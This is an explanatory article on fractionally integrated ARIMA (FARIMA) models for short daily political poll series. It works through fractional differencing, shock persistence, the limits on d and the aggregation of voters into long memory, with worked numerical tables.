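# Fractionally integrated ARIMA (FARIMA) models for short daily series in politics and social media

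## What does an ordinary ARIMA model assume about how long a shock lasts?

A FARIMA (fractional autoregressive integrated moving average) model is a statistical model for forecasting a series of regular measurements, such as a candidate's daily standing in the polls or the daily number of posts about a minister. Many writers call it ARFIMA. It extends ARIMA, a family of models that George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out in an influential 1970 book and that forecasters still use routinely. Both models have a parameter, d, which governs how long the effect of a surprise lasts. They differ only in that d must be a whole number in ARIMA but can be a fraction in FARIMA.

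Suppose a candidate has polled around 40% for months, then a scandal breaks and the next daily poll shows 34%. Every ARIMA model implies how much of that six-point loss will remain the next day or two weeks later. The analyst largely determines this by choosing d, often before considering how long the effect of a scandal might last.

### The parts of an ARIMA model

The candidate's daily shares form a time series, which is a set of values ordered by time. We write yₜ for the share on day t. A lag is the number of days back in the series, so the value at lag 1 is yesterday's and the value at lag 7 is from a week ago. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between the series and its values k days earlier. If it is high at lag 1, a day with a high share tends to follow another day with a high share.

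A series is stationary when its statistical properties (mean, variance, autocorrelations) stay constant over time. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, a set of teaching notes on forecasting, explains that stationarity is useful because a forecaster can simply predict that those properties will be the same in the future as in the past. A candidate's support is roughly stationary if it wobbles around 40% all year, but not if it drifts from 25% to 45% and never settles.

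ARIMA has three parts, and its full label, ARIMA(p,d,q), gives the size of each.

- The autoregressive part (AR) makes today's value depend on the previous p values.
- The moving-average part (MA) makes today's value depend on the previous q shocks. A shock, or innovation, written εₜ, is the part of today's value that nobody could have predicted from the past.
- The integrated part (I) is differencing. Before fitting anything else, the analyst replaces the series with its day-to-day changes, d times over. With d = 0 the series stays as it is.

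A piece of shorthand holds these together. The backshift operator B moves a series back by one day, so that Byₜ = yₜ₋₁ and B²yₜ = yₜ₋₂. The daily change yₜ − yₜ₋₁ is then (1 − B)yₜ, and the whole model fits on one line:

φ(B)(1 − B)^d yₜ = θ(B)εₜ

φ(B) contains the autoregressive weights and θ(B) the moving-average weights. When d = 0, yₜ stands for the distance from the long-run mean. A fitted ARIMA model applies the same weights to every shock, so the effects of a scandal and of an unusual batch of respondents either fade at the same rate or both persist.

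### Fading within a week, or never

Suppose the analyst picks d = 0 and the simplest autoregression, AR(1), with a coefficient of 0.67. Each day the candidate's expected distance from 40% is 0.67 times what it was the day before. Of the six points lost, about four are still missing after one day and 2.7 after two. Because the loss shrinks by the same proportion every day, the decay is exponential, with a half-life of about 1.7 days.

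If the analyst picks d = 1 and adds nothing else, the model is a random walk, yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, in which each day's value is a random step away from the last. Statisticians call the d = 1 case a unit root. The candidate's old average of 40% is not in the equation, so the model gives the share no tendency to return to it. The best forecast for tomorrow and every later day is 34%.

| Days after the 34% poll | AR(1), coefficient 0.67 (d = 0) | Random walk (d = 1) |
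|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 34% |
| 2 | 37.3% | 34% |
| 3 | 38.2% | 34% |
| 7 | 39.6% | 34% |
| 14 | 40.0% | 34% |

Each choice of d still leaves the analyst some flexibility. In a stationary ARMA model (ARIMA with d = 0), an AR(1) coefficient of 0.95 lengthens the half-life to about two weeks, and extra AR and MA terms can change the path over the first few days, but the effect of the shock always ends up fading exponentially. With d = 1, the same terms change how much of the shock becomes permanent, but some part of it always does.

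Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson (2000), in *Fractional integration methods in political science*, call the choice between d = 0 and d = 1 a "knife-edged" decision. Political scientists have disagreed, for example, over whether party popularity in Britain behaved as a random walk, in which shocks last permanently, or as a stationary series, in which they fade. Statistical tests often fail to settle such a dispute. The Dickey–Fuller test takes d = 1 as its null hypothesis, while the KPSS test takes d = 0, and Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson note that the two kinds of test often give conflicting results for the same data.

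### When the truth lies in between

The effect of a real scandal would probably not look much like either column of the table. Perhaps some of the lost supporters return within days, others over several months, and the last few around election day. A model could match that pattern if the effect of a shock faded completely but slowly, with no fixed half-life.

Series of this kind have long memory. *A brief history of long memory* (Graves, Gramacy and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual definition: a stationary series has long memory when its autocorrelations over all lags have no finite sum. The AR(1) example has short memory, because its autocorrelations are 0.67, 0.45 and 0.30 at lags 1, 2 and 3, and the sum over all lags from 1 onward is only about 2. In a long-memory series the autocorrelations decline as a power of the lag, slowly enough that the sum grows without limit.

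A series with long memory can still lose much of a shock by the next day. Ito (2017), in *Long Memory and Fractional Differencing*, plots how a shock fades in a fractional series with d = 0.45 and in an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.95. By the formulas behind the plot, the fractional series keeps 45% of the shock after one step and the AR(1) keeps 95%. After 100 steps, about 4% is left in the fractional series and 0.6% in the AR(1). Long memory refers to this slow decay at long lags, so it may be of limited help in forecasting a few days ahead.

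An analyst who sets d = 0 for such a series will tend to forecast too quick a recovery. *On Long Memory Origins and Forecast Horizons* (Vera-Valdés, 2020) describes these short-memory forecasts as too optimistic. It gives the example of an engineer who builds a dam too low after assuming that a run of wet years will soon end. A campaign manager makes the same mistake by expecting the scandal to fade by the weekend.

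Setting d = 1 errs in the opposite direction, because differencing keeps the daily changes and discards the level. Changes of down six, up one and down half a point don't show whether the candidate is now above or below the old average, so the forecast contains no pull towards it. Differencing can also create patterns in the data. If a candidate's share varies randomly around 40% with no memory, it usually falls after an unusually high day, and differencing alone gives the daily changes an autocorrelation of −0.5 at lag 1. Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson warn that this over-differencing inflates the moving-average estimates in the fitted model.

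Crato and Taylor (1996), in *Stationary persistent time series misspecified as nonstationary arima*, calculated how much squared forecast error increases when an analyst mistakes a stationary long-memory series for one that needs full differencing, and they judged the increase serious. Its size depends heavily on the forecast horizon and on how persistent the series is. In the simpler case of an AR(1) series with true coefficient φ, the mean squared error of a random-walk forecast h days ahead is 2/(1 + φ^h) times that of the correct model. With φ = 0.67, the typical error (the square root of that ratio) is 9% larger one day ahead and 37% larger a week ahead. With φ = 0.95, it is 1% larger one day ahead and 9% larger a week ahead.

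Those figures are for a rival forecaster who knows φ exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate both φ and the mean, which adds error. Sanchez and Pena (2001), in *Properties of Predictors in Overdifferenced Nearly Nonstationary Autoregression*, found that for a stationary series very close to a unit root, the over-differenced model can forecast slightly better than the correct one because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The advantage varies with the horizon and with other features of the series.

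Another argument for differencing is that it can reduce bias, the average signed forecast error. According to *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, an over-differenced model tends to be less biased than the correct model. In one-day-ahead random-walk forecasts, each error is one day's change, so the errors add up to the last value minus the first, and dividing that by the number of forecasts leaves very little bias. This is a weaker argument than it sounds, because large positive and negative errors can cancel out.

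So d = 1, though wrong, is a reasonable approximation over a few days, at least for a very persistent series. Anyone arguing for a fractional d at short horizons has to account for this.

### From the Nile to FARIMA

The idea of long memory came from research on dam design. Harold Hurst spent most of his career in Egypt studying the Nile, and needed to know how large a reservoir must be to supply a country through dry years. Graves and colleagues describe his method. He took a record of n years, kept a running total of each year's deviation from the average flow, measured the gap between the highest and lowest points of that total, and divided by the standard deviation. The result represents the ideal dam's height. If the years were independent of one another, it should grow in proportion to n^0.5. In 1951 Hurst reported an average exponent of about 0.72 across 690 series, including rainfall,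 tree rings and sunspots, which suggested that high years tended to cluster together for longer than they would by chance.

His estimation method was poor because it forced the fitted line through a fixed starting point, which pulled both high and low estimates towards 0.72. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the hydrologist James Wallis corrected the method in the late 1960s and still found significant evidence of long memory in many of the same kinds of data.

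Mandelbrot had by then proposed a model, fractional Gaussian noise, that reproduced Hurst's finding. Hydrologists could not adjust its short-run behaviour, and many disliked its implications anyway. Vit Klemeš asked what physical mechanism could let one year's temperature have an effect centuries later, though he allowed that such mechanisms might exist in human affairs. ARMA models could also reproduce Hurst's effect over a record of limited length. When Keith Hipel and Ian McLeod fitted both kinds of model to six long geophysical series in 1978, the ARMA model performed better on all six. This result matters for anyone with 100 days of polls, because the failures of a short-memory model are even harder to detect in a short record.

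FARIMA removed the need to choose between d = 0 and d = 1. Granger and Joyeux (1980), in *An Introduction to Long-Memory Time Series Models and Fractional Differencing*, and, independently, Hosking (1981), in *Fractional Differencing*, kept the Box–Jenkins equation but let d take fractional values, so that (1 − B)^d subtracts a weighted sum of all past values, with weights that decline slowly. The parameter d could then model the slow fading of a shock, while p and q modelled the first few days. According to Ito, part of the motive was the worry that whole differencing removes too much. Granger and Joyeux called the forecasting benefits only "potentially useful". Political scientists took up the method in the 1990s. Box-Steffensmeier and Smith (1998), in *Investigating Political Dynamics Using Fractional Integration Methods*, recommended it for questions such as how stable the American party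 system is, where the behaviour may fall between d = 0 and d = 1.

### How forecasters keep score

The extra flexibility has to be tested on data that were not used to fit the model, because a model with more parameters will nearly always fit the past better. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the standard procedure. The forecaster fits the model to a training period that ends at the forecast origin, the last day of data the model may use, and predicts the value h days later (the horizon). The forecaster then compares the prediction with the held-out data, moves the origin forward, and repeats the process. For daily polls, a horizon between one day and about two weeks counts as short.

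This yields less evidence than it appears to when the series is short. For example, suppose a series has 120 daily polls and the first seven-day-ahead forecast is made on day 80. Moving forward one day at a time produces 34 such forecasts, but the 40 held-out days contain only five complete weeks that do not overlap. One scandal during those days could determine which model appears more accurate.

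Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing a whole series before splitting it, because the smoothed values near the forecast origin then contain information from later days. Published polling averages often involve smoothing, so a tester has to check that each day's figure uses only the polls available by that day.

The usual summary of the errors is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. The forecaster squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

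RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)/n]

Root mean squared error is in the same units as the series (percentage points, for a poll), and lower is better. Because the errors are squared, one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Some studies report the error at a single horizon, such as the seventh day. Vera-Valdés averages over every step up to the horizon, which combines the first day with later days that are harder to forecast.

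An RMSE means little without a benchmark. The minimum benchmark is the no-change forecast, which repeats the last known value at every horizon and requires no parameter estimation and almost no computation. Hewamalage and colleagues note that if the series is a random walk with no further pattern, no method can beat this forecast except by luck. On series close to a random walk, better methods often improve on it by only a few percent.

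Suppose the next three polls for the candidate at 34% come in at 34.5%, 35.5% and 36% (the numbers are invented). The AR(1) forecasts from the table are too high on all three days, with an RMSE of about 1.9 points. The no-change forecasts, which repeat 34% each day, are too low on all three, with an RMSE of about 1.5. A model with a slower fade could have beaten both, but it could have reduced the no-change RMSE by less than 1.5 points.

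## What is fractional differencing, and which values may d take?

Fractional differencing extends ordinary differencing to fractional values of d. An analyst can subtract yesterday's value from today's once (d = 1) or repeat the step (d = 2), but there is no obvious way to do it 0.4 times. Granger and Joyeux, and also Hosking, therefore expanded (1 − B)^d as a series in B, which works for both fractional and whole powers.

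### The weights on past days

Whole powers expand into a few terms. For example, (1 − B)² = 1 − 2B + B², so differencing twice turns yₜ into yₜ − 2yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂. When d is a fraction, the binomial series gives an expansion that never ends:

(1 − B)^d = 1 − dB − [d(1 − d)/2]B² − [d(1 − d)(2 − d)/6]B³ − …

The number in front of B^k is the weight on the value from k days ago. Call it w_k. Then w₀ = 1, and each later weight follows from the one before:

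w_k = w_(k−1)(k − 1 − d)/k

For d = 0.4, w₁ is −0.4, w₂ is −0.4 × 0.6/2 = −0.12, and w₃ is −0.12 × 1.6/3 = −0.064. The first five weights are 1, −0.4, −0.12, −0.064 and −0.0416. With d = 1, the same rule gives 1, −1 and then only zeros, which produces the ordinary daily change. Researchers usually write the weights with the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions, but the numbers are the same.

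For any positive d, the complete set of weights adds up to zero (Hualde and Nielsen, 2022, *Fractional integration and cointegration*), so fractional differencing turns a constant series into zeros, just as ordinary differencing does. Since today's weight is 1, the weights on past days must add up to −1. Ordinary differencing puts all of this −1 on yesterday. With d = 0.4, yesterday gets 40% of it, and the days more than a month back together still get about 17%.

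Suppose a candidate with a long-run average of 40% polls 41, 40, 42, 39 and 34% on five successive days. To take the fractional difference on day 5, the analyst starts with that day's distance from the average, −6, and adds the weighted distances of the four earlier days:

−6 − 0.4(−1) − 0.12(2) − 0.064(0) − 0.0416(1) = −5.88

| Day | Share | Distance from 40% | Ordinary difference (d = 1) | Fractional difference (d = 0.4) |
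|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | +1 | none | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 42% | +2 | +2 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 39% | −1 | −3 | −1.86 |
| 5 | 34% | −6 | −5 | −5.88 |

On day 4 the share drops by three points, and the ordinary difference is the whole drop. The fractional difference is smaller because it subtracts only 40% of the previous day's +2, plus a little for day 1. It therefore keeps more information about where the share stands relative to 40%. The calculation assumes that the candidate stood at exactly 40% on every day before day 1, which matters in a short series.

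### The full equation

A FARIMA(p,d,q) model combines this operation with the autoregressive and moving-average parts of ordinary ARIMA:

φ(B)(1 − B)^d(yₜ − μ) = θ(B)εₜ

Here μ is the long-run mean (when the series has one), φ(B) = 1 − φ₁B − … − φ_pB^p, and θ(B) = 1 + θ₁B + … + θ_qB^q. Some authors write θ(B) with minus signs, so two programs can report the same θ coefficient with opposite signs.

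The left side is easiest to read from the inside out. The analyst subtracts the series' mean and fractionally differences the result, which removes the slow-fading dependence. This should leave an ordinary short-memory series, which p autoregressive and q moving-average terms describe. The usual conditions on φ(B) and θ(B) ensure that their own effects die away and that they share no factor, since a shared factor would cancel and make the coefficients impossible to identify.

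*Long Memory Process* (Lee, 2005) explains that only d matters at long lags because its effects decay as a power of the lag, while those of the φ and θ coefficients decay exponentially. The simplest case, FARIMA(0,d,0), has no φ or θ terms, so d alone determines the autocorrelations.

### How much of a shock is left

To see what a shock does later, the analyst reverses the differencing. In a FARIMA(0,d,0) model this gives yₜ − μ = (1 − B)^(−d)εₜ, which writes today's value as a weighted sum of today's shock and all earlier ones. The weights come from the same series with −d in place of d:

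ψ₀ = 1, ψ_k = ψ_(k−1)(k − 1 + d)/k

So ψ_k is the fraction of a shock that remains after k days. The table compares two values of d with the AR(1) and the random walk from the scandal example.

| Days after the shock | FARIMA(0,d,0), d = 0.4 | FARIMA(0,d,0), d = 0.7 | AR(1), coefficient 0.67 | Random walk (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1 |
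| 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 1 |

The d = 0.4 series retains less of the shock than the AR(1) through day 4 and more from day 5 onward. After two weeks it retains 9%, compared with 0.4% for the AR(1). For the six-point scandal, that is about half a point against almost nothing, and a daily poll with a sampling error of a point or two would hardly show the difference.

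The d = 0.7 series also loses about as much of the shock in the first day as the AR(1), 30%, but the rest fades more slowly, with 42% of the shock left after a week, 35% after two weeks and 19% after 100 days. We would expect the candidate who fell from 40% to 34% to have recovered to only about 37.5% after a week.

For large k, ψ_k shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(d−1), so a shock's effect has no fixed half-life. With d = 0.7, each halving takes about ten times as long as the one before. The effect falls below half its initial size on day 4, below a quarter on day 43 and below an eighth after about 430 days.

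Adding an autoregressive term changes how much of a shock remains in the first days. With d = 0.4 and φ₁ = 0.3, 70% of a shock remains after one day instead of 40%, and 21% after seven days instead of 14%. At long lags, the response approaches 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, times that of the model without the term, but it still declines at the rate set by d.

### How slowly the autocorrelations decline

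The autocorrelations of a FARIMA(0,d,0) series with d below 1/2 follow a similar rule:

ρ₁ = d/(1 − d), ρ_k = ρ_(k−1)(k − 1 + d)/(k − d)

With d = 0.4, ρ₁ is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The AR(1) in the tables has a coefficient of 0.67 so that the two series have the same correlation between one day and the next, and their autocorrelations differ only from lag 2 onwards.

| Lag in days | FARIMA(0,d,0), d = 0.2 | FARIMA(0,d,0), d = 0.4 | AR(1), coefficient 0.67 |
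|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.000 |

Only 14% of a shock remains after a week, yet days a week apart have a correlation of 0.45. The correlation is this high because a great many older shocks each still have a small effect on both days.

At long lags, ρ_k declines in proportion to k^(2d−1). With d = 0.4 the exponent is −0.2, so doubling the lag reduces the autocorrelation by only about 13%. The decline is slow enough to count as long memory whenever d is above 0, but long memory can be faint, as in the d = 0.2 column. In 100 days of data, chance alone easily produces sample autocorrelations of ±0.1, so an analyst would struggle to detect the autocorrelation beyond the first few lags.

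Studies in physics and hydrology often report the Hurst exponent H instead of d. For a stationary FARIMA series, H = d + 1/2, so d = 0.4 corresponds to H = 0.9. Hurst's average of H = 0.72 corresponds to d = 0.22.

The slow decline also makes the mean hard to estimate. Robinson's *Long Memory Models* gives the rule that the variance of an average over n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(2d−1), compared with 1/n for a short-memory series. By the standard formulas, 100 days of a FARIMA(0,0.4,0) series determine its mean about as precisely as three independent observations would, compared with about 20 for the AR(1). A forecaster who relies on the series returning to its mean therefore has only a rough estimate of that mean.

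### Why 1/2 and −1/2 are the limits

The upper limit comes from the variance. In a FARIMA(0,d,0) series today's value is the sum of ψ_kεₜ₋ₖ over all past days, and the shocks are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(yₜ) = σ²(1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + ψ₃² + …)

where σ² is the variance of one shock. Since ψ_k shrinks like k^(d−1), its square shrinks like k^(2d−2). Lee's proof uses a standard result about infinite series: the sum of 1/k^s is finite only if s is greater than 1. Here s = 2 − 2d, so the sum is finite only if d is below 1/2.

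The variance rises steeply as d approaches 0.5. It is 2.1σ² at d = 0.4, 3.6σ² at 0.45 and 16σ² at 0.49. At 0.5 it is infinite, so a series with an unlimited past can't be stationary.

The lower limit comes from the reverse calculation, which recovers today's shock from today's value and the past ones. A model that allows this is called invertible, and analysts use the calculation to compute the residuals of a fitted model. Its weights are the w_k, which shrink like k^(−1−d), so by the same argument as before, their squares have a finite sum only if d is above −1/2. Hualde and Nielsen show that a FARIMA series can still be defined from the shocks for lower values of d, and that it is then stationary but not invertible. The over-differenced poll from the previous section, with d = −1, is an example.

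Adding AR and MA terms that meet the usual conditions does not change either limit. This is why many textbooks and programs define FARIMA only for d between −1/2 and 1/2.

### What each range of d means

When d is **between −1/2 and 0**, the series is antipersistent, meaning that a rise today makes the following days slightly lower than they would otherwise have been. With d = −0.3, the autocorrelations at the first three lags are −0.23, −0.07 and −0.04. McLeod (1998), in *Hyperbolic decay time series*, notes that this can happen when an analyst differences a nonstationary series. His example is annual electricity consumption in the United States from 1920 to 1970. After taking square roots and differencing twice, he fitted a fractional model with d = −0.45 and a standard error of 0.15. Its AIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, was 1011.5, against 1020.4 for an ARIMA(0,2,1)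 model (lower is better). Adding back the two rounds of differencing gives a d of about 1.55 for the square-root series.

**Between 0 and 1/2.** The series is stationary and has long memory, and a shock fades completely.

**For d from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1**, the variance is no longer fixed, but a shock still fades completely. Lee emphasises that these are separate properties because writers on unit roots often treat "nonstationary" as if it meant that shocks last for ever. The proof uses daily changes. If d = 0.7, the changes have d = −0.3, and a shock of +1 affects them by 1, −0.3, −0.105, −0.0595 and so on. The running total gives the effect on the level, which is 1, 0.7, 0.595, 0.5355 and so on, as in the table of shock responses. For any d below 1, the effects on the changes add up to zero over the full infinite sequence, so the effect on the level fades to zero.

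The variance still keeps growing, because new shocks arrive faster than the old ones fade. If a series with d = 0.7 starts from a known level, its standard deviation after 100 days is about three times that of a single shock, compared with ten times for a random walk. The candidate's support therefore has no normal range that holds in every period, although the spread grows slowly enough that a few months of data may look stationary.

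This range matters most for politics. *Forecasting daily political opinion polls using the fractionally cointegrated VAR model* (Nielsen and Shibaev, 2016) reports that studies of polls in several countries commonly estimate d at between about 0.6 and 0.8. For quarterly approval of the US Congress, Box-Steffensmeier and Tomlinson estimated 0.72 with a standard error of 0.23, so they could rule out d = 0 but not d = 1.

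When **d = 1**, the FARIMA(0,d,0) model is a random walk. Every ψ_k equals 1, so a shock is permanent. At d = 0.99 a shock eventually fades, but so slowly that the two models barely differ over two weeks.

### Fitting d near 0.7 with software made for stationary series

The manual for Stata's *arfima*, a command for fitting these models, defines long-memory processes as stationary. Software built on that definition needs d to be below 1/2, yet typical polls have a d near 0.7. The usual solution is to split the operation in two:

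(1 − B)^0.7 = (1 − B)^(−0.3)(1 − B)

The analyst differences the series once in the ordinary way, estimates d on the daily changes, and adds 1. If the program returns −0.3 for the changes, d is 0.7 for the polls. Johansen and Nielsen (2012), in *The role of initial values in conditional sum-of-squares estimation*, call this the difference-and-add-back approach and say that two earlier studies of British polls used it. Differencing removes μ, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate it.

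After the first step, the fractional part restores the pull back towards the old average that is missing when d = 1. After a shock of −6 points, a model with d = −0.3 for the changes predicts rises of 1.8, 0.63 and 0.36 points over the next three days, followed by ever smaller rises that eventually bring the total to 6 points.

The approach requires some idea of d beforehand. If the true value is 0.4, differencing takes it to −0.6, below the lower limit of −1/2. If it is 0.7 and the analyst doesn't difference the series, it is above the upper limit of 1/2. In both cases the estimate tends to fall near the limit, so a reported d of 0.49 or −0.49 is a reason to try the other version of the series, differenced or undifferenced. Values near 1/2 are a problem either way, because differencing moves them close to −1/2. *Gaussian pseudo-maximum likelihood estimation of fractional time series models*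 (2011) covers estimation when the analyst doesn't know which range d lies in, and its results apply to a least-squares method that needs no prior differencing.

### When the series has a first day

The weights in (1 − B)^d extend over an infinite past, but a series of daily polls has a first day. On day 5 the analyst has only four earlier values, so the sum has to be cut off there. In *Fast calibration of weak FARIMA models*, Ben Hariz, Brouste and colleagues (2022) follow the common practice of setting all values before day 1 to zero. For a series measured from its mean, this amounts to assuming that every earlier value equalled the mean. They prove that the effect of this disappears as the sample grows. Robinson (2006), in *Conditional-sum-of-squares estimation of models for stationary time series with long memory*, remarks that with long memory, unlike short memory, it is "not straightforward"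 to show that the truncation is negligible.

Such results are about very long series, but a campaign may provide only 100 daily observations. Suppose d = 0.4 and the candidate stood five points above the long-run average throughout the month before the first recorded poll. Leaving out that month makes the fractional difference about 1.1 points too high on day 5 but only 0.05 points too high on day 100. The error is concentrated in the first days, but those days make up a sizeable part of a series of 60 or 100 observations.

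A truncated sum also fails to remove the mean. The complete weights add up to zero, so they cancel any constant, but the first five weights for d = 0.4 add up to 0.37. If the analyst forgets to subtract the mean, a constant level of 40% leaves 40 points on day 1, 24 on day 2, 15 on day 5 and 4.3 on day 100. With d = 0.7 the remainder is smaller, about 0.5 points on day 100. Fitting the model to this spurious downward curve would change the estimates of d or the other coefficients.

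Truncation can also be part of the model. When d is 1/2 or more, the infinite sum of past shocks has no finite variance, so the definition must give the series a starting point. Hualde and Nielsen describe two ways to do this. The first treats the daily changes as a stationary fractional series with an infinite past and adds them up from day 1. The second has no shocks before day 1 and works for every d, including exactly 1/2, which the first excludes.

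Under the second definition, a series with d below 1/2 begins with too little variance because the older shocks are missing. *Efficiency improvements in inference on stationary and nonstationary fractional time series* calls such a series only "asymptotically stationary". With d = 0.4, the variance is about 80% of its final value on day 100 and 84% on day 250. Anyone who simulates short series to test a forecasting method should therefore generate a long run-up and discard it, or use a method that doesn't truncate. Ito adds that the two definitions can lead to different critical values for statistical tests even in large samples.

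Johansen and Nielsen examined how much the missing past matters for real polls, using monthly Gallup polls on the Conservative and Labour parties in Britain from January 1951 to November 2000. They converted the shares to log-odds, a scale on which 50% becomes zero, and estimated d at 0.77 for the Conservatives and 0.69 for Labour. They then treated the records as if they began in January 1961, hiding the first 120 months, and calculated how far the hidden values would bias the estimate of d from the remaining 479.

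The bias depended on how the level of the series was treated. Leaving the series uncentred, which in effect assumes a past at 50%, gave a bias of 0.45 standard errors for Labour and −0.05 for the Conservatives, whose hidden values were closer to 50% just before the cut. Subtracting the average of the observed months reversed the pattern, giving the Conservative series the larger bias. Estimating a starting level together with d was the most reliable option and left little bias in either series.

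For Labour, a bias of 0.45 standard errors is only about 0.016 in d. But the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the series, so with 100 observations it would be several times as large. Analysts sometimes set aside the first few observations to stand in for the missing past, and this reduced the bias when the level was uncentred. But when Johansen and Nielsen estimated the starting level, setting observations aside increased the bias, so an analyst with a short series can use every day of it.

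## Why would opinion polls have long memory?

Dolado, Gonzalo and Mayoral (2000), in *Long Range Dependence in Spanish Political Opinion Poll Series*, describe a theoretical reason economists once had to expect d = 1 in opinion polls. Suppose people back a party in proportion to the benefits they expect if it wins. If they already use all the information they have, their expectations change only with news, which nobody can predict. Support then follows a random walk plus some brief noise, so a scandal permanently lowers support.

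However, most estimates of d for polls fall below 1. The leading explanation is that a poll share is an average over voters whose memories differ in length. If some forget a scandal within days and others hold it against the party for years, its effect on the average can fade more slowly than any exponential, even though its effect on each voter fades exponentially. Clive Granger derived this result for economic data in 1980. Box-Steffensmeier and Smith applied it to American party identification in 1996, and Byers, Davidson and Peel applied it to British voting intentions in *Modelling Political Popularity* (1997).

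### From one voter to the national average

A person either supports a party or doesn't, so the model tracks the probability p that a given voter supports it. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which is awkward for an equation that adds up shocks. Byers, Davidson and Peel (2005), in *The Long Memory Model of Political Support*, therefore use the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. The log-odds of voter i follow an AR(1):

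y_(i,t) = c_i + α_i y_(i,t−1) + ε_(i,t)

The shock ε is the effect of news on that voter. The same news can affect voters differently, as when a tax cut pleases one person and angers another. The constant c helps set the level to which the voter returns. The coefficient α, which lies between 0 and 1 but never equals 1, sets how much of the voter's last position carries over to the next period. It is near 0 for floating voters and near 1 for committed voters.

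After k days, a voter retains α^k of a shock. Suppose half the electorate has α = 0.2, the other half has α = 0.95, and the same bad news hits everyone. The table shows how much of the news's effect on the log-odds remains. The last column replaces the two groups with a continuous Beta(0.7, 0.3) distribution of voters.

| Days after the shock | Floating, α = 0.2 | Committed, α = 0.95 | Half and half | Continuous spread |
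|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

The half-and-half electorate loses much of the shock on the first day and the rest slowly, which looks a little like long memory. But once the floating voters have forgotten, only the committed group's exponential decay is left, and after 100 days almost nothing remains. An ordinary ARMA(2,1) model describes this average exactly. Genuine long memory needs some voters with α = 0.99, some with 0.999, and so on towards 1, so that some voters still remember the shock at every lag.

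### How the mix of voters determines d

The Beta(u,v) distribution is a convenient way to describe such a spread. It covers values between 0 and 1 and has two positive parameters. A small v puts many voters close to α = 1, and a small u puts many close to α = 0.

Take a shock that hits all voters equally. A voter with α = 1 − 1/k still retains about 37% of it after k days, and voters with a much lower α have forgotten nearly all of it. So the average effect after k days depends mainly on how many voters have an α above roughly 1 − 1/k. Under a Beta(u,v) distribution that fraction shrinks in proportion to k^(−v). In a FARIMA model, the remaining effect of a shock shrinks in proportion to k^(d−1). Equating the two exponents gives

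d = 1 − v

With v = 0.3, d is 0.7. If u also equals 1 − v, the electorate's response to a shock matches that of a FARIMA(0,0.7,0) model at every lag, which is why the last column of the table repeats the values from the previous section. With any other u, the two share only their long-run rate of decay. A Beta(2, 0.3) electorate also has d = 0.7, but it retains 87% of a shock after one day and 61% after a week, compared with 70% and 42% for the FARIMA(0,0.7,0) model. A FARIMA model would need AR or MA terms to capture the difference, and over a week those terms could matter as much as d.

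Separate shocks to individual voters lead to another formula. They push the average in no particular direction, so we have to work with covariances instead. An AR(1) voter contributes a covariance at lag k in proportion to α^k/(1 − α²). For voters with α near 1 − 1/k, the denominator is about 2/k, so each contributes an amount proportional to k. Multiplying by the fraction of such voters gives k^(1−v). The autocovariances of a stationary FARIMA series shrink like k^(2d−1), so

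d = 1 − v/2

*Long Memory, Fractional Integration, and Cross-Sectional Aggregation* (Haldrup and Vera-Valdés, 2015) proves this for v between 1 and 2, where d is below 1/2. Dolado and colleagues also use it for smaller v.

Researchers disagree on which formula to use for polls. Byers and colleagues (2005) give d = 1 − v, although they describe the news as specific to each voter. Dolado and colleagues allow for both individual and common shocks, and argue that the individual ones dominate because they produce the larger d. That argument holds at very long lags, but it does not account for the size of the shocks. Averaging over 30 million voters shrinks independent individual shocks by a factor of about 5,500 but does not shrink a common shock. Davidson and Sibbertsen (2004), in *Generating Schemes for Long Memory Processes*, reach the same conclusion for a related model, in which the individual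 parts average out to zero. Pollsters also usually interview new people each time, so one respondent's private reasons do not carry over to the next poll. For national polls, d = 1 − v therefore seems the better formula.

A forecaster can ignore the dispute and estimate d directly from the polls. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to use that estimate to draw conclusions about voters. A d of 0.7 implies v = 0.3 under one formula and v = 0.6 under the other. With u fixed at 0.7, the fraction of voters with an α above 0.95 is 35% under the first formula and 13% under the second.

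The unit of time should not matter much. A voter who retains 90% of a shock over a month retains about 99.6% over a day, but changing the unit does not change the shape of the distribution of retention rates near 1. If the argument is right, an estimate of d from monthly polls should also apply to the underlying daily opinion.

### Where the argument is vulnerable

Researchers have good evidence that voters differ. *The dynamics of party support for New Labour, 1991-2008* (2017) used a British household panel that interviewed the same people over those years. It found that only a third of its English sample contemplated moving to or from Labour, and that most of those who never changed were averse to the party. But people who never move add nothing to long memory, because they don't respond to shocks. The argument depends on people who do respond and then take months or years to return, and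 as Robinson notes, enough of them must be close to α = 1.

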